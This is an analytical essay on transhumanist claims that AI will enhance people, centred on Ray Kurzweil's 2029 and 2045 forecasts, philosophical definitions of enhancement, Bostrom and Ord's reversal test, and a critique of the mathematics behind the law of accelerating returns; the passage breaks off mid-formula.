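# Transhumanist claims that AI will enhance human beings, and how to judge them

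## What transhumanists claim AI will do for human beings

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. Its supporters have looked to many technologies over the past century, but since the 1980s they have come to place their main hopes in computing. Many now expect artificial intelligence to find treatments that stop ageing and to extend the brain, and some expect it to replace the brain altogether. The most detailed and widely read version of this view comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human beings to merge with their machines around 2045.

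Transhumanist ideas have spread well beyond the movement's members. The anthropologist Abou Farman describes the movement as a mainly American, secular project that grew up alongside Silicon Valley. By the time he published his encyclopedia entry, *Transhumanism* (2022), brain implants and mind uploading had gone from the concerns of a few futurists to fairly common goals.

### From Haldane to the Transhumanist Declaration

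Transhumanists like to point out that the wish to exceed human limits is old. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with prehistoric burial rites. A recognisably modern version of the wish appeared in Britain in the 1920s, when the biologist J. B. S. Haldane speculated about reproductive technology and space travel. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, like Haldane a left-wing scientist, imagined brains that live on without their bodies. The reference site Critical Posthumanism lists both men as forerunners of transhumanism.

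The name "transhumanism" is usually credited to the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who published an essay with that title in 1957, though historians dispute whether he coined the word. Huxley held that humanity as a whole could "transcend itself" if it wished, and he wanted a deeper inner life and "techniques of spiritual development". The essay is an odd founding text because, as Farman observes, it leaves out the machines and space travel that Huxley and Haldane had speculated about elsewhere.

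Transhumanist claims about AI go back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This argument describes how machines would overtake people but not how people would improve, so transhumanists have had to add the claim that people can advance along with the machines.

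Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who promoted freezing the dead for later revival, wrote in 1972 about storing personalities in electronic data banks. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He later called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs". Also in 1988, a young philosopher named Max O'Connor moved from Britain to California, where he renamed himself Max More. With a colleague who went by Tom Morrow, he launched a journal and an institute under the name Extropy, meant as the opposite of entropy. The Extropians gave the movement a meeting place and an interest in every sort of enhancement technology.

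Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In 1983 he declared a technological singularity inevitable, and in 1993 he expanded the argument in a paper for a NASA symposium. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) identifies three mechanisms in Vinge's paper: technological progress keeps accelerating, machines eventually improve themselves, and people race to build such machines because nobody wants a rival to have them first. Fisher and Severini also describe an earlier prediction by the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", and he went on to predict that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

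In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. The Transhumanist Declaration of that year predicted that people would redesign the human condition, including ageing, suffering and the limits of the intellect, and claimed that people have a moral right to use technology on themselves.

### Ray Kurzweil and his dates

Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. He discovered computers in 1960, at twelve, and later built systems for text and speech recognition and musical synthesis. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers can't get them to work. He began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving so that he could design products for the world they would be released into.

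Kurzweil developed the models into books. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the 21st century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) added the date 2029, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045. He returned to both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He has also worked at Google since the 2010s, where his title is "principal researcher and AI visionary", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He says he got the job after he asked Google co-founder Larry Page to invest in his two-week-old company and Page offered to buy it instead.

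These are the main claims, with the dates he gave in the 2024 book and in talks and interviews since:

| Date | Claim | What he expects to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Human-level AI | Computers pass a demanding Turing test and match skilled people in most fields |
| Around 2032 | Longevity escape velocity | Medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes |
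| 2030s | Brains linked to the cloud | Nanorobots connect the neocortex to computers outside the body |
| Around 2045 | The Singularity | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold or more |

Each row needs some small print, because Kurzweil has described the same event in different ways.

The 2029 claim began as a forecast about the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil still uses that test in the 2024 book, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he calls much harder than other versions. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) reports his broader prediction that by 2029 a computer will do anything a human can do. In a Guardian interview that ZME Science quotes, he says AI will reach the level of the most skilled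 people "in most respects", though prize-winning screenplays and deep philosophical insights may take a few more years. A system could pass for human in conversation and still fail at a good deal of skilled work, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 will first have to say which of these three versions they are judging.

Kurzweil's claim about ageing is narrower than the headlines suggest. He told Science Friday that a person who lives through a year now uses up twelve months of life expectancy but gets about four back from medical progress. He expected the four to become twelve, the point called escape velocity, between 2029 and 2035. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, he narrowed this to around 2032 and said people would have to follow the science carefully to get the full benefit. He also said that this "will solve aging as we know it", though an accident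 could still kill anyone. By July 2026 the claim had become the headline of Gefen's *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (2026), which reported that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced. Escape velocity describes only the rate at which life expectancy rises, so a population could reach it, at least for a while, by postponing deaths in old age without making anybody younger. Kurzweil also has a personal interest in the date. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports that he takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living to see it.

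The brain link is the most specific of the four as engineering. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil described computerised devices the size of blood cells that would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it wirelessly to the cloud. This would extend into the cloud the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which he pictures as some 300 million pattern recognisers and which the skull keeps from growing. He predicted this for the 2030s and still does. By the time it happens, he writes, the machine part of a person's mind will provide thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. His publisher's jacket copy is looser and describes people connecting their brains to AI "by 2045".

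Kurzweil defined the Singularity in 2005 as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life would be "irreversibly transformed". In 2024 he defined it as the merger itself, the point at which people expand their minds with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. In both books the word is a metaphor from physics, and he does not claim that anything becomes infinite. He put the gain in intelligence at "many millions-fold" in the 2024 book, a millionfold in the 2025 talk, and a billionfold in an older radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*. These figures need not conflict, because the billion referred to the whole human and machine civilisation and the million to individual minds. But he offers no unit for measuring a millionfold increase in intelligence, and computing power per person, though measurable, is a different quantity.

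Kurzweil disagrees here with Good and Vinge. When an interviewer asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden explosion, he said no, growth would be fast and exponential but would not jump. Nautilus' review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) draws the same contrast between runaway machines and machines that become part of people. In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report, said that he still stood by both of his main dates, 2029 and 2045.

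### Four routes to a better human being

Claims about AI and enhancement run together four ways of changing what a person can do, and they have little in common technically.

AI can serve as an external tool, with the new ability in a device or service rather than in the person. Kurzweil already counts this as enhancement. He told Fortune that phones and search engines are "very literally brain extenders", even though most of them are not physically connected to anyone. People dispute whether using these tools makes a person more capable, or only makes the person and tool more capable together while the tool is available.

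AI can also design medicines, which change the body itself, by searching through candidate molecules far faster than a laboratory could. Kurzweil's favourite examples are Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, whose design he says AI helped to pick in two days, and AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. He expects simulated biology to work through "all kinds of diseases". Much of this would be ordinary medicine, which restores health. It becomes enhancement in the transhumanist sense only when it holds off ageing itself or lifts someone above healthy functioning. Kurzweil also expects nanorobots to repair organs from the inside, but a Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) complained that he gives little detail about the science they would need.

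Brain implants connect the nervous system to a computer. In the October 2024 interview, Kurzweil pointed to two paralysed patients who could control a computer through an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. He granted that this is not yet what he means. A person who controls a computer by thought still has to look something up and wait for the answer. Kurzweil wants the answer to arrive as a thought, so that the person cannot tell which part of the mind produced it. That would require a device that puts ideas in throughout the neocortex, whereas the existing one carries commands out of a small patch of brain. Healthy people would also need a reason to accept the implant.

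Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, would replace the brain with a working copy of it run as software. It depends on a philosophical premise that none of the other routes needs. As Farman reconstructs the argument, all matter, including the brain, consists of patterns of information or can at least be captured as such patterns, and computers can store and transform information, so a mind can move from neurons to silicon. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles objects that this brings back the separation of mind from matter that materialists are supposed to have given up. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil, argued that more computing power is a different thing from consciousness. Even a perfect emulation might not preserve the person, since the copy could wake up and report feeling fine while the original died. Kurzweil himself asks whether the copy would be the same person.

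Success on one of these routes is therefore weak evidence for the others. A chatbot that drafts a good contract does not make it more likely that a robot can sit safely in a capillary, and a working nanorobot would not answer Searle's objection. Transhumanists often answer by appealing to continuity. As Farman reports the argument, nobody can coherently accept hearing aids and refuse neural implants. This has no bearing on whether or when implants will work, though it may be a fair reply to someone who finds them distasteful. Kurzweil argues that the routes are connected because they all draw on computation, and that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. His case for linking them depends on this trend, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

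### Inevitable, or only likely

Transhumanists disagree with each other more than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Some are free-market libertarians, the dominant strain in Silicon Valley, while others, such as the sociologist James Hughes, want regulation and broad access. Farman also describes Mormon transhumanists, and Russian ones who see survival as a collective project rather than something individuals buy for themselves. Moravec expected robots to succeed humans, while Kurzweil expects humans to become something close to robots.

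Transhumanists differ in how confident they are that AI will transform society, and this is the disagreement that matters most for judging their claims. Fisher and Severini call people who expect such a transformation "transformationalists" and divide them into weak ones and strong ones, who hold that it is inevitable. Vinge took the strong position in 1983, when he said that the process leading to the Singularity could not yet be predicted but that this was "not important" because the outcome was certain. Fisher and Severini regard Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity our "destiny", as the most ambitious defender of the strong view. He grants that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that a successor always takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. He extends that curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe full of intelligence.

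Fisher and Severini use Bostrom as their example of the weak version. In a 2009 paper, he named two conditions for what he calls posthumanity: present trends in technology have to continue, and superintelligence has to be feasible. He thought both conditions were likely to hold but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini suspect that some of the old certainty returns in his later work. The two positions should still be judged differently. One well-documented case of a trend that stalled for good, with no successor, would be a serious problem for a theory of destiny, while Bostrom could respond by lowering his estimate.

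Bostrom goes further in separating transhumanism from its forecasts, writing that it does not depend on the feasibility of superintelligence, uploading or molecular nanotechnology. He is right about its values, since a person can think it would be good to live to 150 in full health and also think that nobody now alive will do it. But someone who tells the public that ageing will end in 2032 cannot use this defence, because they are making a prediction that has to be judged on its accuracy.

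### The charge against the storytellers

Critics often criticize the people who make transhumanist predictions rather than the predictions themselves. In *The Language Labyrinth* (2021), a chapter on the vocabulary of AI, Rainer Rehak wrote that proponents of transhumanism "either really believe in or profit from those narratives, or both". He cites Kurzweil's 2005 book for this remark. Earlier in the chapter, he gives "transhumanist zealots of the singularity" as an example of the believers and companies that sell AI as an example of those who profit.

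The line combines three separate questions. They are whether the evidence supports the claim, whether its proponents hold it as a faith that no evidence would change, and whether telling the story serves somebody's interest. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a zealot may be right about the date of human-level AI, a company that profits from a working implant may describe it honestly, and a disinterested scientist can be wrong.

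Rehak's own chapter is an example. He supported his scepticism by writing that no available method seemed to promise a path to human-like general intelligence, a judgement that the language models of the next five years made look hasty. This doesn't undermine his remark about motives, which never depended on that judgement. For the same reason, the remark cannot show that Kurzweil is wrong.

So the evidence has to come first: the growth argument, the record of forecasts whose dates have passed, and what medicine, implants and AI tools have achieved so far. If the claims held up against that evidence, the motives of the people making them would not matter for judging them. Where the claims do not hold up, it is worth examining whether faith, and then money, explains why intelligent people make them anyway. Rehak also has a more basic objection, to the word "enhancement" itself. He argues that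 remembering more, running faster and living longer are what a technologist would want from technology, and that it is far from obvious that everyone else wants the same.

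## Deciding what counts as an enhancement

Rehak's objection to the word "enhancement" matters in practice because no one can check a claim of enhancement until someone says what will improve, and in whom. The slogan "AI will make us smarter" leaves out nearly all the details needed to test it, but answering a few questions can supply them.

### From a slogan to a claim

Anyone judging an enhancement claim first needs to know which ability is supposed to improve. "Smarter" could mean recalling more facts, reasoning better about an unfamiliar problem or writing a report in half the time, and a tool could improve one of these while worsening another. They also need to know who benefits, because a tool that lifts beginners to the average may do nothing for experts, and a claim about "us" doesn't show that difference. Measuring the improvement requires a comparison group, since people who practise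 a task get better at it anyway. A forecast needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. The last step is to test people again without the device to see whether the improvement remains.

One version that would pass is that, by the end of 2030, healthy adults who have worked with an AI assistant every day for a year will solve more unfamiliar reasoning problems, with the assistant switched off, than similar adults who have never used one. This may well be false, but a research team could test it. Without the words "with the assistant switched off", the claim would be about what a person and a machine can do together, which is much easier to satisfy.

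The switching-off test shows whether a gain is in the person or in the device. If it is in the device, people keep it only while the device works and they can afford whatever its maker charges. Such a gain can still be worth having. Glasses, for example, are useful even though they stop working when the wearer takes them off. Kurzweil could also object that nobody would routinely unplug part of their own neocortex.

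### Rival definitions

Whether even a well-measured gain counts as an enhancement depends on the definition, and philosophers have several. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) compares the main ones. Much of the literature counts any intervention that increases a capacity's normal function, such as by sharpening hearing or lengthening attention. A second approach counts only interventions that go beyond health, and classes those that restore it as treatment.

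The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. In *Well-being and enhancement*, Hirsch (2025) discusses a standard example of two short boys, one with a hormonal disorder and one who is short because of his genes. Growth hormone would be treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although both suffer the same bullying. Laser eye surgery can be both at once, correcting short sight and leaving the patient with better than 100% vision. The distinction is still useful for judging transhumanist claims, because it rules out counting a cure for a disease as proof that people are overcoming human limits.

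Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane dropped the threshold. On their "welfarist" definition, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances. In a 2014 paper with Earp, they concluded that having less of a capacity can be an enhancement. A drug that dulls a soldier's memories of combat might qualify. Too much empathy can exhaust a grief counsellor, and hyperthymesia, an excessive memory for one's own past, can interfere with ordinary life.

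The trouble with this definition is that it depends on what a good life is. Hirsch points out that its defenders never quite say what that is, and that different theories of well-being would count different things as enhancements. If well-being depends even partly on a person's own attitudes, nobody can call a device an enhancement without first asking the person who will use it.

Definitions with goodness built in also make it easy to assume a benefit without showing it. *Enhancement for well-being is still ethically challenging* quotes the philosopher John Harris: "If it wasn't good for you, it wouldn't be enhancement." On that definition, every enhancement is good, but somebody still has to show that a given implant is an enhancement. A speaker who demonstrates faster recall, calls it enhancement, and then assumes it is good has skipped that step.

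Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, avoids this by defining a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above anything a current human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and emotion. He then argues separately that some posthuman lives would be very good, while conceding that others could be wretched. He sets aside whether any of this is feasible. Anyone checking a claim can likewise establish the gain in capacity first, then argue about whether it makes life better.

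### Gains that vanish when everyone has them

Some gains help one person but would be worthless if everyone had them. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* calls a good positional when what it is worth to one person depends on how much of it everyone else has. Height is the usual example. A man who grows four inches may gain an advantage over other men, but if everyone grows four inches, nobody does. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) adds that clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Health is mostly not positional. A woman whose arthritis goes away loses nothing when her neighbour's does too, and when a disease is infectious, people benefit from their neighbours' recovery.

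People disagree about how much of the value of intelligence comes from having more of it than others. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asked what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord answer that diseases need cures and scientific questions need answers, however many clever people there are. Bostrom tries to isolate the benefit to the individual by imagining people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments. He guesses that the most gifted would work at least as hard as the rest to develop their gifts, though there would be nobody to impress. But he admits that gifted people may have become so because they wanted it more to begin with.

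Intelligence is probably positional in some situations, such as a job interview, but not in others, such as trying to understand a diagnosis. A careful study of AI tools could correctly find that applicants who use a chatbot to write their cover letters do better than those who don't. But once every applicant uses one, the advantage disappears, and they all have to keep using it to stay level.

### Whose idea of better

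Rehak argues that computer scientists borrowed words such as "learning" and "deciding" as loose metaphors, and that people lost sight of the metaphors' limits as the words spread through publicity departments and newspapers into politics. He thinks transhumanism makes the same mistake in full. Its supporters speak of fixing and updating the human operating system, and so they think of improving people as an engineer would think of improving a machine, by giving it more storage, more speed and a longer working life.

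Rehak objects that this technical idea of the good passes for neutral. He asks whether most people share it, and whether short memories and short lives are the most pressing problems for technology to solve. He also thinks the list suits an economy that measures and ranks everything, and that it carries fantasies of strength and control. Because its supporters treat these values as absolute, they leave no room for people who think a society should negotiate what is good. He calls the conflicting sets of values "regimes of enhancement". Immortality, for example, cannot enhance someone who does not want to live forever. Transhumanists who accepted this could keep their own regime, but only as one among several.

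The central point of this argument is sound. The claim that people will be enhanced combines a forecast, such as that they will remember more, with a judgement that the change is good, and evidence for the forecast does not settle the judgement. Thomas (2024) gives this some support in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, where he observes that transhumanists aim at "super" longevity, intelligence and well-being but say least about well-being, the hardest of the three to measure.

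Rehak is weaker on motives and on what people want. A wish can be reasonable even if it suits a competitive economy. He also asks what most people want without offering evidence, though Bostrom had already collected some. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64% said yes when a later question asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. So technologists are not the only people who want a longer life. These findings concern years or decades, though, and the jump from 27% to 64% suggests that the answers depend heavily on the question.

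Rehak's doubt about general intelligence has aged badly, and so have two of his other technical remarks. He put artificial neural networks at hundreds or thousands of neurons, far too low for the largest language models even in 2021, and he saw no sign that the gap between such networks and human cognition would close soon. His argument about values doesn't depend on any of these remarks. If a machine really could double people's memories, it would be more urgent to ask whether they wanted that.

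In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) makes a similar complaint about the word "superhuman". She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Researchers can reply that they only mean better than any person at a particular task, and chess programs have been superhuman in that sense for decades. Vallor accepts that machines can have superhuman speed or accuracy, but she rejects the inference that this makes them more than human. People make the same inference when they assume that a faster, larger memory makes someone a higher kind of person.

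### The reversal test

Many people who dislike the idea of a much longer life would also hate a shorter one. Bostrom and Ord find this suspicious, because psychologists have shown that people strongly favour whatever they already have. In a study of Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6% chose a cheaper, less reliable option. Customers who already had the less reliable service were almost as likely to keep theirs.

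In the reversal test, someone who thinks that increasing a smoothly varying quantity, such as the length of a healthy life, would be bad overall must also say whether decreasing it would be good. If they say no, they must believe that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current human lifespan were one. The objector needs to give a reason to believe in this coincidence. Without one, attachment to the status quo is a more likely explanation for the objection.

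Bostrom and Ord apply this to *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council's members worried that life might lose some of its worth if its end were out of sight. They also said they would not favour shorter lives and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who holds all three views needs an argument, and that the Council dropped the subject without giving one.

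Someone might argue that longer lives would be good once people had them but that the change itself would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer with a double reversal. Suppose that pollution is about to shorten healthy lives, and a treatment that slows ageing would exactly cancel the loss. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, and everyone who had the treatment can expect to live longer than people did before the pollution. Should they take up heavy smoking to get back to the old lifespan? Anyone who finds this absurd has accepted the longer life and whatever disruption comes with it.

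This is a good argument against someone who calls longer life bad but cannot say why. It is less convincing for memory, because memory is not one quantity. A person might want to remember more names and fewer humiliations. Earp and colleagues think that most traits have a best range that varies with circumstances, and hyperthymesia gives a concrete reason to suspect that near-total recall lies outside it. This is the kind of reason needed to meet the test. Bostrom himself says it is not obvious how much forgetting is desirable.

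The reversal test also does little to answer Rehak. Someone can have no interest in immortality without thinking that 80 years is the perfect length for a life, because they may care more about other things and want the money and talent to go there. The test can expose an inconsistency in how people rank more and less of one quantity, but it cannot establish which quantities matter.

Bostrom and Ord also note in a footnote that their test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. A few more healthy years would be a small change, but Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence would be an extremely large one, so the test lends it very little support.

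### When the change is radical

The philosopher Nicholas Agar bases his objection on this difference in size. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now possible for human beings. He argues that people value certain experiences and achievements as human beings, and that someone who changed enough would lose their connection to them. The new life might be excellent by the standards of the being who lived it without being a good choice for the person deciding now.

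Susan Levin, also a philosopher, argues in *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021) that these plans rest on a mistaken picture of the mind. She says transhumanists value reason too highly and treat it as separable from emotion, as though engineers could strengthen one and weaken the other. In her view, the two are so closely connected that such a project would damage the capacities a good human life depends on.

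Bostrom had answered similar objections in 2008. One was that a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, since each plant thrives in its own way. He replied in part that radical change need not end a person's existence. Small children grow into adults with vastly greater abilities and forget most of their early lives, yet nobody calls this a misfortune for the child. He thinks the case is strongest when the change is gradual and freely chosen, and people keep their memories, old capacities and many of their relationships.

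This argument succeeds against the idea that profound change is bad in itself. It is weaker against Agar, because adults know what adulthood is like and can tell that it is worth reaching, while nobody knows this about posthuman life. Bostrom relies on the testimony of people further along, such as 90-year-olds who want another year, but nobody can testify about life beyond present human experience. He also concedes that it is less clear whether a person would survive radical cognitive enhancement than radical life extension. This difficulty is acute for Kurzweil's forecast, in which the machine part of the mind would dwarf the biological part. Bostrom agrees with Levin that thought and emotion overlap, but whether anyone can greatly increase one without harming the other is an empirical question that philosophical argument cannot settle.

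### Leaving it to the individual

Transhumanists can try to avoid these disputes by letting everyone decide for themselves. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) says that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancement technologies they use. Others speak of "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's body or to refuse modification. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, is irritated by critics who put "enhance" in scare quotes. In *A False Account of Transhumanism*, he suggests that a critic who does this may be arrogantly implying that he knows better than transhumanists how they should enhance themselves.

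The appeal to choice has force against anyone who wants to forbid enhancement because they find it distasteful. It also fits Rehak's regimes quite well, since someone who wants to live to 170 and someone who doesn't can each follow their own values. But Thomas sees it as a way to avoid saying what enhancement is, and to make individuals responsible when it goes wrong.

People can also choose things that do them no good. Hirsch gives the extreme case of cosmetic surgery for a patient with body dysmorphic disorder, whose distress comes from a distorted view of their appearance. Choice helps least with positional goods, where each person's decision changes what the others lose by refusing. A student who turns down a memory implant that all her classmates have accepted has used her morphological freedom, but she may still lose her university place to one of them.

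## Checking the law of accelerating returns

Individuals will face the choices that transhumanists want to leave to them only if the technology arrives. Kurzweil is confident that it will, and roughly when, because of his law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented it as a law of evolution in general, both biological and technological. He argued that progress speeds up because people use the best tools of one period to build the tools of the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of acceleration also increases. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. By his estimate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

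Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of how many instructions per second $1,000 bought on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, were only the fifth technology on the chart, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected them to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend.

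### The derivation

In 2005 Kurzweil put the argument into equations. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, begins with two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

V is the speed of computation that a given sum of money buys, in calculations per second. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and dW/dt is the rate at which that knowledge grows as time, t, passes. The constants c₁ and c₂ convert one quantity into the other. In words, twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power for the money, and twice the computing power makes knowledge grow twice as fast. Putting c₁W in place of V gives

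dW/dt = c₁c₂W

and the solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. Knowledge grows like money at compound interest, by the same percentage every year, and computing power grows with it.

Kurzweil then lets the resources that people put into computing grow too. He calls them N and assumes that they grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), where c₃ is the amount at the start and c₄ is the growth rate. New knowledge now depends on how much computing people buy as well as on how good it is, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution becomes

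W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. In ordinary exponential growth the doubling time is constant, for example two years, but in a double exponential each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil saw this pattern of shrinking doubling times in his 49 machines.

Kurzweil considers the equations cautious because improvements to computers usually multiply one another's effects, whereas V = c₁W only adds them. For example, a circuit that doubles speed and an algorithm that doubles it again give four times the speed.

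The algebra is correct, so any weakness must be in the assumptions. One assumption is that W is a separate quantity from V. Nobody has measured the world's knowledge of computer design, and Kurzweil gives it no unit. If V is always c₁ times W, then W is just V divided by a constant, and the two starting equations reduce to the claim that computing power per dollar grows by a fixed percentage a year, which is what the derivation was supposed to explain.

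Another assumption is that c₂ stays constant, so that a given amount of computing adds as much to knowledge in 2050 as it did in 1950, no matter how many of the easy discoveries have already been made. The equations also leave out almost everything else needed to build better computers, such as researchers, laboratories and chip factories. These can only enter through N, and Kurzweil assumes the growth of N without deriving it. Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy for a long time, but not once it makes up most of the economy.

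### Changing one exponent

Changing how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more shows how much depends on these assumptions. Let knowledge, W, start at 1 and grow at the rate dW/dt = W^a. Kurzweil's basic model has a = 1. Each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before if a is below 1, and more if a is above 1. For any a other than 1, the solution is W = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a)). One unit of time is how long knowledge would take to double at the starting rate.

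| a | Effect of doubling knowledge on the rate of discovery | W at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 36 |
| 0.8 | Rises by 74% | 243 |
| 1 | Doubles | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | Rises by 114% | Reaches infinity at t = 10 |
| 2 | Quadruples | Had already reached infinity at t = 1 |

Changing 0.8 to 1 in the equation alters the result about ninetyfold, even though the difference seems small for something as vague as world knowledge. Going from 1 to 1.1 replaces steady growth with infinite knowledge in finite time.

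Kurzweil knew that the exponent mattered. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes dW/dt = W², and he points out that even this modest formula leads to a mathematical singularity. He sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. He prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the logarithmic term represents a network effect, because he argues that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. This again gives a double exponential, which he says matches the trends to date. Because he chose the formula partly for its fit to the data, it can't serve as independent support for extending the trends. Every variant in the appendix grows at least as fast as an exponential, and he did not try an exponent below 1.

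In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) analyses the same family of equations for AI that improves AI. He confirms that Kurzweil's middle course exists. Growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, for example when an AI's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Ord also highlights what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to the improved system it helps to build. Growth can't head for infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Designing, training and testing a model takes time, and once people and machines can't shorten that time any further, the faster-than-exponential phase would probably end.

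### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured something close to the missing exponent in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided each field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending adjusted for wages. This ratio, which they called research productivity, was falling in almost every field they examined, from crops to medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every thirteen years.

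Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of roughly 14% from one doubling to the next. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, an industry with a constant number of researchers would have had an exponent of about 0.8, which corresponds to the row of the table that ends at 243.

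Kurzweil can correctly reply that the industry did not keep its staff constant, and that growing resources are part of his model. But in his appendix, growing resources turn ordinary exponential growth into double exponential growth, while chip companies had to add researchers at an exponential rate just to maintain ordinary exponential growth. They cannot do that forever, because population and budgets are limited.

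AI could change this, because it could do the research. Ord sets out the standard equation, which comes from Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is constant and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it runs. Research labour is then A multiplied by the available computing hardware, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

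If chips are representative, λ would be much the larger of the two, which is the best theoretical case for Kurzweil's feedback loop. Across the whole economy, research productivity has fallen much faster relative to the progress achieved than it has for chips, and the exponent could easily be below 1. The calculation also assumes that AI can replace researchers in every part of the work, including running physical experiments. Ord adds that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, as more copies run on the same hardware, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

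### What $1,000 bought

Unlike W, computing power per dollar is something people can check. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

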